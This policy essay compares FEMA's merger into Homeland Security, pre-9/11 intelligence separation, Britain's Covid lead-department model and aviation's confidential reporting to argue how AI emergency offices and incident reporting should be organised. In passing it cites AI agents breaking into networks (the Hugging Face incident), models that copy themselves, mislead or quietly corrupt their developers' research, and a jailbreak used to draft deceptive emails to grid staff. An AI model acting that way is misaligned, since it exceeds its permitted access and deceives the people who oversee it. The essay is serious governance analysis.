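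Officials disagreed about how much money FEMA lost to the Department of Homeland Security. Michael Brown, FEMA's director from 2003, told the Senate inquiry that it had lost $77.9 million over three budget years, a 14.8% cut in its discretionary spending. The department's finance chief accepted a figure of only $25 million, and its deputy secretary said the charges paid for shared services such as copier maintenance. FEMA's acting operations chief said the charges left him without the money to fill vacant jobs, which made up between 15% and 20% of the agency's positions.

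In 2004 the department also moved many of FEMA's grants for helping states and cities prepare for disasters to another office. According to the House inquiry into Katrina, *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), Brown warned that separating preparation from response would cut FEMA off from the local officials it had to work with in a crisis. The next secretary, Michael Chertoff, thought preparation should also draw on the Coast Guard and the intelligence units, and many fire chiefs agreed. In July 2005 he announced that he would move FEMA's remaining preparedness work as well, but that change took effect only after Katrina, so it cannot explain the failures during the storm.

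The merger reduced one kind of favouritism. Previously, states with members on FEMA's oversight committees received more disaster money. *The Political Economy of FEMA* finds that this advantage disappeared after the merger, although states politically important to the president still had disasters declared more often.

### How planning tilted towards terrorism

The department officially planned for all hazards. It used 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out what states and cities needed to be able to do, and 12 of them concerned terrorism, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out. (This is the pilot study that rated 13 government capabilities against AI scenarios.)

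Despite the tilt toward terrorism, government auditors found that 30 of the 36 essential capabilities for first responders applied to both terrorist attacks and other disasters, according to *A Failure of Initiative*. People need evacuation routes, shelter and water whether a bomb or a storm has damaged their city. The department also pointed out that its 2004 grants had bought $925 million of communications equipment that would work in any emergency.

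The damage was worse where local officials had to justify each purchase or exercise. New Orleans was denied permission to spend grant money on cheap, flat-bottomed aluminium boats for police and firefighters to use in flood rescues. Alabama took part in about 50 exercises a year, and almost all of them had to feature a terrorist plot to qualify for federal money, although state officials thought natural disasters were much more likely.

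Researchers disagree about whether counterterrorism took money from preparing for other hazards. Perrow writes that spending on disasters shrank and that three of every four preparedness grants went to counterterrorism. Roberts finds that grants for emergency preparedness and natural disasters rose slightly between 2001 and 2005. He thinks terrorism took up officials' attention instead, because states were busy writing plans for attacks and often neglected their plans for storms.

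American AI policy similarly emphasizes hacking, as in the June 2026 executive order and CISA's early AI exercises. Many of the skills developed this way would be useful in any AI emergency, but a team that wanted to rehearse its response to a pathogen or a deceptive model might have to present the scenario as a cyberattack to get funding.

### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans at the end of August 2005. The federal response was slow and sometimes absurd. Evacuation flights waited while officials looked for more than 50 air marshals and enough security screeners. FEMA paid for trucks to haul 91,000 tons of ice, mostly to places where nobody received it. Three days after the storm, FEMA director Michael Brown said on television that the government had only just learned that thousands of people were stranded without food or water at the city's convention centre.

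The inquiries gave several explanations, and most of them are probably right. The House committee emphasised the size of the storm, and thought the same federal system would have succeeded in a smaller disaster. FEMA's response was in some respects its largest ever. The Senate inquiry also blamed unqualified leaders, tight budgets, unfilled jobs and FEMA's move into the department. Brown had previously spent about ten years as a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association, and almost nobody in his front office had worked in emergency management before joining FEMA.

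State and local failures also contributed to the catastrophe, which Roberts calls overdetermined. Contractors had built some levees badly, and local officials ordered the evacuation too late. He thinks Katrina would have caused heavy losses even under Witt's FEMA, which was far better prepared for a catastrophe than the agency of 2005.

Perrow doubts that the storm's severity explains the kind of mistakes officials made. If they were overwhelmed, one would expect panic or exhaustion, but many insisted on rules that made no sense in the circumstances. Volunteer doctors had to stand by because they had no licence to practise in Louisiana. He suggests that years of low morale had made employees afraid to act without permission, but he was writing within weeks of the storm and admits that he knows of no research to support this.

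FEMA's position inside the Department of Homeland Security may have reduced its funding for disaster planning. In 2004 officials from 50 organisations rehearsed the response to a fictional hurricane, "Pam", that closely resembled Katrina. The money ran out before they had worked out how to evacuate people or what to do if communications failed, and the resulting plan left many items "to be determined". FEMA had asked for $100 million for this kind of planning in the 2004 budget year, and the department had refused. An independent FEMA might have received the money, but the White House budget office also turned down some of its requests.

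The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, compared FEMA's performance before and after the merger and thought many of the criticisms were unfounded. FEMA had coped reasonably well with four hurricanes in Florida in 2004, after it had joined the department. Perrow suggests instead that reporters may not have noticed FEMA's decline because the storms were less serious, and that Florida's importance in that year's presidential election gave officials a reason to try harder.

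### The 2006 reform and FEMA today

*Hurricane Katrina*, the report of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, recommended abolishing FEMA and building a replacement inside the Department of Homeland Security. Congress instead kept FEMA and strengthened it through the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006. The law returned most preparedness work to the agency and barred the secretary of homeland security from moving its main functions elsewhere. It made the FEMA administrator the president's principal adviser on emergencies and required that person to have experience in emergency management and at least five years of executive leadership. It also allowed FEMA to send supplies before a state asked for them.

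FEMA's later results were mixed. The table compares six tests, two under each arrangement.

| Disaster | FEMA's position | Federal performance | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | Independent | Poor | Many political appointees; the best equipment reserved for national security |
| Midwest floods, 1993 | Independent | Much better | Experienced director with the president's support |
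| Florida hurricanes, 2004 | In the department | Reasonable, with some waste | Less severe storms in an important state for the election |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | In the department | Very poor | Inexperienced leaders, empty jobs, an extreme storm and failed levees |
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | In the department, with legal protection | Generally good | Experienced administrator; days of warning |
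| Hurricane Maria, 2017 | In the department, with legal protection | Poor in Puerto Rico | Third major hurricane in about a month; an island with a weak power grid |

Each arrangement produced one good or reasonable response and one bad one. Six disasters are far too few for a statistical test, and the good responses all had some favourable factor besides structure. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that independence alone makes an emergency agency effective. Staffing seems to matter more consistently. The Government Accountability Office found that at the height of FEMA's deployments in October 2017, more than half of the staff were doing jobs that FEMA had not certified them as qualified to do.

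FEMA was short of staff again in 2026. Frank (2026) reports in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* that its workforce fell 22% between January 2025 and June 2026, to 20,300. In August, Cameron Hamilton became its first permanent administrator in more than a year. The administration had removed him as acting head in May 2025, a day after he told Congress that FEMA should not be eliminated.

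The Department of Homeland Security can still redirect FEMA's staff and resources, even though a 2006 law formally protected the agency's functions. In 2025, resources meant for hurricane preparation went to immigration enforcement and border security, according to Campbell and Louis-Charles, disaster researchers who want FEMA to be independent again.

Some members of Congress want to undo the merger. In 2025, a House committee approved a major reform bill that would take FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security (Recamara, 2026, *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*), but the full House had not voted on it by July 2026 (Davidson, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*). Representative Delia Ramirez wants to go further and turn the department's main parts into separate agencies (DiMolfetta, *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from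 idea to legislation*).

The president's own review council instead recommended a smaller workforce and faster lump-sum grants managed by states in its May 2026 report, according to the Congressional Research Service. In November Hamilton told a House panel that FEMA "must be reformed" but gave few details (News From The States, *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly* attributes many of FEMA's problems to more frequent disasters and a lack of training, money and staff, which reorganisation would not fix.

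### Separate agencies before September 11

The attacks that led to the DHS merger are also the best-known case against leaving agencies separate. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report described how the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected terrorist who later became one of the hijackers, to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000. The CIA knew he had a US visa but did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001, and the commission concluded that the CIA had not told the FBI about the visa.

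When the FBI did start looking for him, the separation continued inside the bureau. A criminal investigator offered to help, but headquarters refused because it thought the rules kept intelligence work apart from criminal cases. The commission found that officials had misunderstood those rules. It compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests for a patient with no attending physician in charge.

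Government structure only partly explained the failure to prevent the attacks. The 9/11 Commission considered a failure of imagination the most important, a finding that the House Select Committee's *Executive Summary of Findings* on Katrina later quoted. Few officials had seriously considered that terrorists might use airliners as weapons. Counterterrorism had also competed with other priorities for money and attention. Nobody can know whether better-coordinated agencies would have found the hijackers in time.

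The 9/11 Commission proposed a joint centre where CIA and FBI staff would work side by side, rather than a merger of the two agencies. President Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center in August 2004, and Congress put it into law that December. The centre can see intelligence from across the government and plan operations that involve several agencies, but its director cannot order the agencies to carry them out. It coordinates the work, while specialised agencies lead it. This arrangement had a serious test in December 2009, when a passenger tried to bomb an airliner bound for Detroit.

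In November 2009 a Nigerian banker warned the US embassy that his son had come under the influence of extremists. On Christmas Day the son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, but his bomb malfunctioned. The National Counterterrorism Center had access to the father's warning and to other reports that pointed to a plot. A White House review found that agencies had shared the information but had not put it together. The Senate intelligence committee found that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking every terrorist threat.

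So the centre had improved access to information but had not required anyone to follow it up. A shared desk for AI incidents could fail the same way. It might hold a victim's report and a developer's odd alert, with no analyst responsible for checking whether the two are connected.

Perrow thinks the larger merger achieved even less. In *The Disaster after 9/11* (2006) he calls the department dysfunctional and argues that the most effective security improvements happened outside it. The absence of another attack on the scale of September 11 doesn't prove that either reform worked, because airlines also strengthened cockpit doors and the government greatly expanded surveillance.

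### Britain's lead departments and Covid-19

The United Kingdom kept its emergency functions separate and had different problems. Its health department was the lead department for pandemics when Covid-19 arrived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. It assumed that the virus would spread whatever officials did, so it concentrated on coping with the sick and dead. It included little on preventing infections through mass testing, contact tracing or border controls. Mengesha and colleagues add that the plans did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms. Preparing for an influenza pandemic was reasonable, since the danger is real, but the government was wrong to build nearly all its plans around one.

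Britain's experience weakens the argument that merging offices lets one scenario crowd out the others. American planning concentrated on terrorism inside a huge combined department, but British planning concentrated on influenza under a single lead department. One scenario can evidently dominate under either design, and separating AI threats would not prevent it. A loss of control office could spend ten years preparing for a model that copies itself to other computers and still be unprepared for one that quietly corrupts its developer's research.

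The inquiry accepted that a lead department suits an emergency that stays largely within its own field, such as a flood. It thought the arrangement did not suit "whole-system" emergencies, which affect every part of government. The health department could plan for hospitals, but it had neither the authority nor the knowledge to plan for closed schools or millions of people who could not work. A ministerial committee meant to oversee such risks had not met since 2017.

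Leadership, money and the severity of the virus also contributed. In 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, and raised the need for contact tracing and quarantine plans. They did not follow this up properly, though the structure did not prevent them from doing so. From 2018, preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took staff away from pandemic planning. The health service was already close to capacity. A new virus that spread before people felt ill would have been very hard to contain even with good plans.

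Of the inquiry's ten recommendations, the most important here was to abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. The inquiry also recommended a single ministerial committee, a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, outside "red teams" to challenge official thinking, and an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

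In its January 2025 reply, the government agreed that the Cabinet Office should have a stronger role in whole-system emergencies, but kept lead departments for individual risks because they have the expertise and contacts. It didn't commit to the new statutory body. It ran a large pandemic exercise in the autumn of 2025, and in 2026 outsiders challenged its assessment of national response capabilities for the first time. Nobody knows yet whether the revised arrangement works better in a real emergency.

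The inquiry's distinction suggests that Britain's lead-department model would suit an AI-assisted fraud but not an AI agent that had entered the systems of hospitals, banks and power companies at once. The main risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years, so a department can hardly lead on them.

### What carries over to AI

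These cases differ from an AI emergency mainly in who has the evidence and the controls. Anyone can see a hurricane, and in 1993 Witt could send communications vehicles to a flood because FEMA already owned them. The government already had the intelligence about al-Mihdhar. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done, and only OpenAI could stop them. Merging every federal AI office in June 2026 would not have given officials those records or the ability to stop the agents.

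The pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues suggests the same. Its raters judged the government least able to improvise when a measure depended on new private infrastructure, such as AI models and the data centres that run them. A two-year reorganisation would be a poor substitute for agreements with perhaps a dozen companies about whom to call, what records they will keep and how they will shut down a model.

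FEMA's troubles inside Homeland Security are more directly relevant. CISA, which is part of the same department, could similarly neglect a loss of control team as it deals with everyday cyberattacks. Congress could protect such a team as the 2006 law protected FEMA, by barring the parent agency from moving its functions and requiring a leader with relevant experience and access to the president. Congress would also have to protect the team's staff and budget, since the law did not stop FEMA from losing a fifth of its workforce.

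Witt's quick success may be a misleading precedent for AI. FEMA handles disasters constantly, including 84 presidentially declared ones in 2023, so a good director can change procedures and see the results within months. An AI office would have to rely mainly on exercises. The abandoned Hurricane Pam exercise suggests that an agency short of money may stop before reaching the hardest questions.

FEMA in its current form could also help in an AI emergency. The main US disaster law lets the president declare a major disaster after a natural catastrophe, or after a fire, flood or explosion of any cause. A blackout caused by an AI agent might not qualify, but presidents often use FEMA outside that law. The Congressional Research Service cites 11 such deployments in 2022 and 2023. FEMA could organise generators, shelter and drinking water for a city without knowing anything about the AI model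 that caused the emergency, so a new AI office would not need to build that capacity.

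## Whether one office can combine enforcement, intelligence and voluntary reporting

One office for AI emergencies could employ prosecutors, intelligence officers and engineers, but each group's work can interfere with the others'. Prosecutors want evidence of a crime, intelligence officers want secrecy, and engineers want the developer to admit a fault before it happens again. FEMA can hand out generators without asking who caused a blackout, but an AI office would have to find out who caused an emergency, and the answer would affect how it treated the company that reported the problem.

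### How the roles get in each other's way

Suppose a developer finds that its agent has broken into a stranger's network. If the office that receives its report can also punish the company, the company's lawyers will want to speak first, and they may tell the engineers to write down as little as possible. The Super Intelligence Force created this problem in October 2026 when it demanded immediate disclosure, because one of its leaders also runs the FTC.

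Promises of leniency can ruin a prosecution. In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North, a former White House aide, immunity so that he would testify about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990 because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses. If an AI office promised a developer immunity in exchange for a report and then let its own prosecutors read it, the developer's lawyers could make a similar argument.

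Intelligence work conflicts with both enforcement and voluntary reporting. A trial can expose a secret source, so spies often prefer to avoid one. They also have reasons to keep a software flaw secret when everyone else needs it fixed. According to former officials, the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and warned the company only after losing control of the hacking tool that exploited it. The WannaCry attackers used that flaw in 2017 to lock computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. If a developer reported an easy way to make its model capable of skilled hacking, an office with an intelligence division would be tempted to keep the method secret and use it.

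Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. This helps with AI incidents, because reports need to include names if they are meant to catch a thief, but usually not if they are meant to teach other developers.

### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation has separated these purposes for about fifty years. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

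The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that pilots would say more to an agency that couldn't suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in April 1976. The FAA still pays for the system.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member fills in a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. Expert analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy. The analysts remove or generalize details that could identify someone, such as the airline and the exact date, before adding the report to a public database. NASA can alert the FAA to an urgent hazard without saying who reported it.

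Reporters get two protections. The FAA may not use the report itself to punish them. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it will also waive the fine or suspension when the reporter meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit to hold a licence.
- The FAA has not found that the person committed another violation in the previous five years.
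- The person sent NASA the report within ten days, which the stamped strip proves.

The FAA can still record that the violation happened. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department, with names attached.

### Whether separation produces more reports

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and now receives around 100,000 a year. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The growth is weak evidence that separating reporting from the FAA encouraged pilots to report, because air traffic also grew and airlines began forwarding reports electronically. NASA also promised anonymity when the separation began, so we can't tell from the totals which of the two persuaded pilots.

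Reporting changed more sharply in Denmark after a 2001 law gave aviation staff confidentiality and protection from punishment, with exceptions for accidents, sabotage and substance abuse. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) reports that the country's air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year. Controllers' reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Denmark relied on legal protection, including penalties for anyone who broke the confidentiality, rather than giving the reports to an outside body like NASA.

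American airlines also run programmes in which an FAA inspector reads employees' reports alongside a company manager and usually a union representative. An enforcer can therefore take part in voluntary reporting if everyone trusts the terms. That trust can be fragile. For example, American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 when the company and the union could not agree on protection from discipline.

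Fear of getting caught also leads people to report. Michal Tamuz, who studied how organisations learn from near accidents, found that pilots reported more to NASA after the FAA began using computers to detect aircraft that flew too close together. Pilots who expected the FAA to detect a violation had more reason to report it and secure the penalty waiver that reporting offered.

A simple calculation shows how leniency and enforcement fit together. Let *F* be the penalty for an incident, *K* the extra penalty for hiding it, and *q* the chance that the government finds out anyway. A company that reports pays a share *r* of the penalty. If it cares only about penalties, it reports when

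*r* × *F* < *q* × (*F* + *K*).

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company faces a $10 million penalty for an incident, plus another $20 million if it is caught concealing it. If a victim has a 50% chance of exposing a break-in, hiding it costs $15 million on average, so the company should report it even at the full penalty. If a near miss has a 1% chance of discovery, hiding it costs only $300,000 on average, so the company would report it only if the government waived more than 97% of the penalty.

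Companies therefore need almost complete immunity to report near misses, but much less to report serious incidents that outsiders will probably notice. Aviation's rules roughly follow this pattern, waiving penalties for honest mistakes but excluding accidents. Real companies also care about their reputations and about fixing the fault, so these calculations are only a guide.

### What AI reporting could copy

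Removing names from reports would hide much less in AI than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, but only a few companies train the most advanced models. Nobody could publish a useful account of the Hugging Face break-in that concealed OpenAI's role. A reporting system for AI could still protect the employee who sent a report, but it would have to rely more on limiting how officials may use it.

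NASA also does not have to stop the incidents that pilots report to it, because the pilot has usually landed by then. An AI agent may still be running when its developer calls. The government would therefore need one channel for emergencies, where callers give names and get an immediate response, and another for near misses. The same staff could run both, provided that near-miss reports stayed out of enforcement files.

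| Job | Aviation | AI in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Take confidential reports | NASA | Voluntary channels at NIST, NSA and CISA; a White House protocol in preparation |
| Investigate serious incidents | NTSB | No standing body; some companies invite outsiders such as METR |
| Write and enforce safety rules | FAA | No general federal safety rules for frontier models; the FTC and Justice Department apply existing law |
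| Stop operations in an emergency | FAA | No clear general power; Commerce used export controls in June 2026 |

Congress also separated investigation, with a 1974 law that took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department on the ground that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. An investigator may have to conclude that the regulator's own rules contributed to a crash, which is hard to do while working for the regulator.

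### Proposals for mandatory incident regimes

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes giving most of these jobs to one agency. Before publicly releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", using test results to argue that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours of discovery.

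The agency would coordinate containment, investigate the cause with access to the model and its records, and order developers to improve their procedures. In Ortega's example, a developer claims its safeguards resist jailbreaks, but someone gets past them and uses the model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The developer reports this after six hours, and the agency warns the grid and gives the police the attacker's details. Twenty days after the report, when the danger is over, the agency investigates how the jailbreak worked and then makes developers test their models against similar jailbreaks.

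The definition is clever because it includes near misses and spares a duty engineer from guessing how much harm an event might cause. But it also rewards developers for claiming as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims. More seriously, the proposal covers only models in public use, while many of the incidents that came to light in 2026 happened during tests.

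Ortega draws on existing rules for aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research. Aviation is an awkward model for a single agency because the NTSB investigates and the FAA writes the rules. Nuclear power fits better because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission receives reports within 1 to 24 hours of an event, investigates, and changes the rules itself. In 2024 a power plant had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, even with no sign of a meltdown.

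Companies will report near misses to their own regulator under some conditions. Nuclear operators have a precise list of events they must report, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has at least two inspectors working at each plant, so it is more likely to discover anything they leave out. An AI agency that depended on companies' goodwill for most of its information could not count on the same level of reporting.

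GovAI's September 2026 recommendations combine compulsion with leniency. Developers would have to report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would close the gap in Ortega's proposal. Sufficiently serious cases, including near misses, would be investigated independently. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its source, and plan repairs and have them checked. GovAI would pilot "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much protection AI developers need before they will report this way.

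### The November 2026 liability guidance

At a meeting on November 12, the Super Intelligence Force shifted its focus from warnings to incentives. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, reports that Emil Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The group also discussed letting banks, energy companies and emergency services disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

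The Force then asked federal agencies for at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the think tank CSIS. The Force argued that AI attacks may have made existing cybersecurity standards outdated. It also wanted clearer, less repetitive reporting rules.

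Accounts differ on whom this protects. Emergent describes a concession to AI companies, while the CSIS summary refers to companies affected by AI-driven attacks. The second reading fits Constantin's account better. Under that reading, the protection would cover a hospital that admitted installing a security update late, but it might do little for the developer whose agent broke in, even though the developer has the records that explain a loss of control.

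A presidential memorandum may settle part of this question. In December the White House was preparing one on a safe harbour for cyber reports, according to *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a South Korean article relaying Bloomberg. Agencies would have 12 months to introduce measures limiting companies' liability for voluntary reports, including reports of incidents they are not legally required to disclose. Companies would still be responsible for cleaning up after incidents and preventing a repeat.

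The memorandum would build on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share technical signs of an attack with the government and bars regulators from using them to take action against a company's lawful activities. The law was due to expire on December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend its protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*). Even if Congress agrees, the law might not cover an account of how a model misled its developer, because it is about cyber threats.

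Federal leniency also doesn't bind state attorneys general or prevent lawsuits from companies whose networks an agent has damaged. For many AI breakouts there may be little federal liability to waive, since Fischer and Presta find that developers mostly bear no legal responsibility for them. Developers probably stay silent more to avoid embarrassment than liability, and legal immunity can't protect them from embarrassment.

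Some critics think the government should not reduce liability at all. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* opposes a separate Senate proposal that would protect major technology companies and restrict state enforcement. A broad safe harbour could let a careless company escape punishment by reporting its own carelessness. Aviation safe harbours exclude deliberate violations and repeat offenders, and an AI safe harbour could do the same.

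When Justice Department officials presented the department's December guidance on what it expects of companies, they highlighted controls on agents, real-time monitoring of the agents' effects and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). These expectations need not conflict with the Force's offer, since the department's general policy already rewards companies that come forward, cooperate and repair the damage. But before calling, a developer would want to know whether the official on the phone could make a promise that bound prosecutors.

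### Who should test the models

The same conflict affects the people who test models before release, because developers will show them more if they trust how the results will be handled. Commerce's AI testing centre depends on this trust because its agreements with developers are voluntary. In November 2026, the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported closer ties between the White House and the centre. Two anonymous former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

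Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right. The centre was poorly placed to resist pressure, since its director lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next one resigned after a few months. It had also stopped publishing its research, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone had altered its findings. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

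A related dispute concerns the NSA, whose director decides which models count as "covered" under the June executive order. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluation, and that OpenAI pushed for Commerce's centre to have a more central role. The NSA has some of the government's best hackers and can compare a model with secret foreign tools. Commerce's centre also tests for biological risks, and developers need not worry that it will save a newly found weakness for spying.

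The civilian centre and the NSA already work together on evaluations, so the government doesn't have to choose one for everything. The civilian centre could run the general tests, receive developers' reports, and call in the NSA for classified questions about hacking. The government would need a written rule on what the NSA may keep. It already has a process for deciding whether to disclose or withhold software flaws, and could extend it to weaknesses in AI models.

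### Firewalls within one office

Supporters of a single office can reply that it could keep these jobs separate. One division could take reports and another could investigate crimes, and a law could bar the first from sharing names with the second. An inspector general or a congressional committee could check that staff obeyed the law. Denmark's experience supports this view, and so does the FAA's participation in the airlines' programmes.

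Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of an intelligence agency, yet it takes voluntary reports from companies that hackers have attacked. Under a 2023 agreement, it seeks a victim's consent before passing their information to the data protection regulator, and the regulator may reduce a fine if the company sought the centre's help. This shows that an intelligence agency can receive voluntary reports, but not that it could also handle enforcement, because the regulator is a separate body.

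A firewall within one office is easier to breach than one between agencies because the same director supervises both sides. During a crisis, the director will want every available fact, and an investigator who knows a useful report exists will ask for it. Companies would remember a single breach for years. Separate agencies can also break promises of confidentiality. In April 2025 the US tax agency agreed to share some taxpayers' addresses with immigration enforcement, after decades of telling immigrants without legal status that it would keep their tax information confidential.

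A single office could probably protect voluntary reports if Congress wrote limits on their use into law and let companies sue over breaches. An internal policy would be much weaker, since the next director could change it. Placing near-miss reports in a body without enforcement powers, as aviation does, is simpler and would make it easier for companies to trust that their reports were protected. A separate reporting desk would cost little because it needs only a small staff, and it could still send urgent warnings to the responders.

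### Limits on emergency power

A single office with all three roles would know every AI company's most damaging secrets and could shut any company down. An official could use that power against a company that had criticised the government, citing secret evidence that outsiders could not check. The Commerce Department already had wide discretion of this kind when it used export controls in June 2026.

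Strong emergency powers can still be worth having. On September 11, 2001, the FAA closed US airspace about an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center. A committee of agencies with equal powers might have taken too long to agree, giving other hijackers time to reach their targets. The better safeguards let an official use emergency powers at once but make it hard to keep using them without someone else's agreement.

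British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days. American law is looser, because a president can renew a national emergency every year and veto Congress's attempts to end it, so Congress usually needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Senator Mike Lee and others have proposed ending most emergencies after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue them.

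Ortega would require the agency's orders on safety procedures to be proportionate to the threat but does not say who would judge whether they are. If the agency ordered a model shut down, a court could review the evidence within days, in secret if necessary. The order could expire unless the official renewed it and published the reasons. An investigator from outside the office could later examine whether the shutdown was justified. Officials would sometimes have to rely on a confidential report to stop a running agent, but the law could bar them from using that report to fine the company that sent it.
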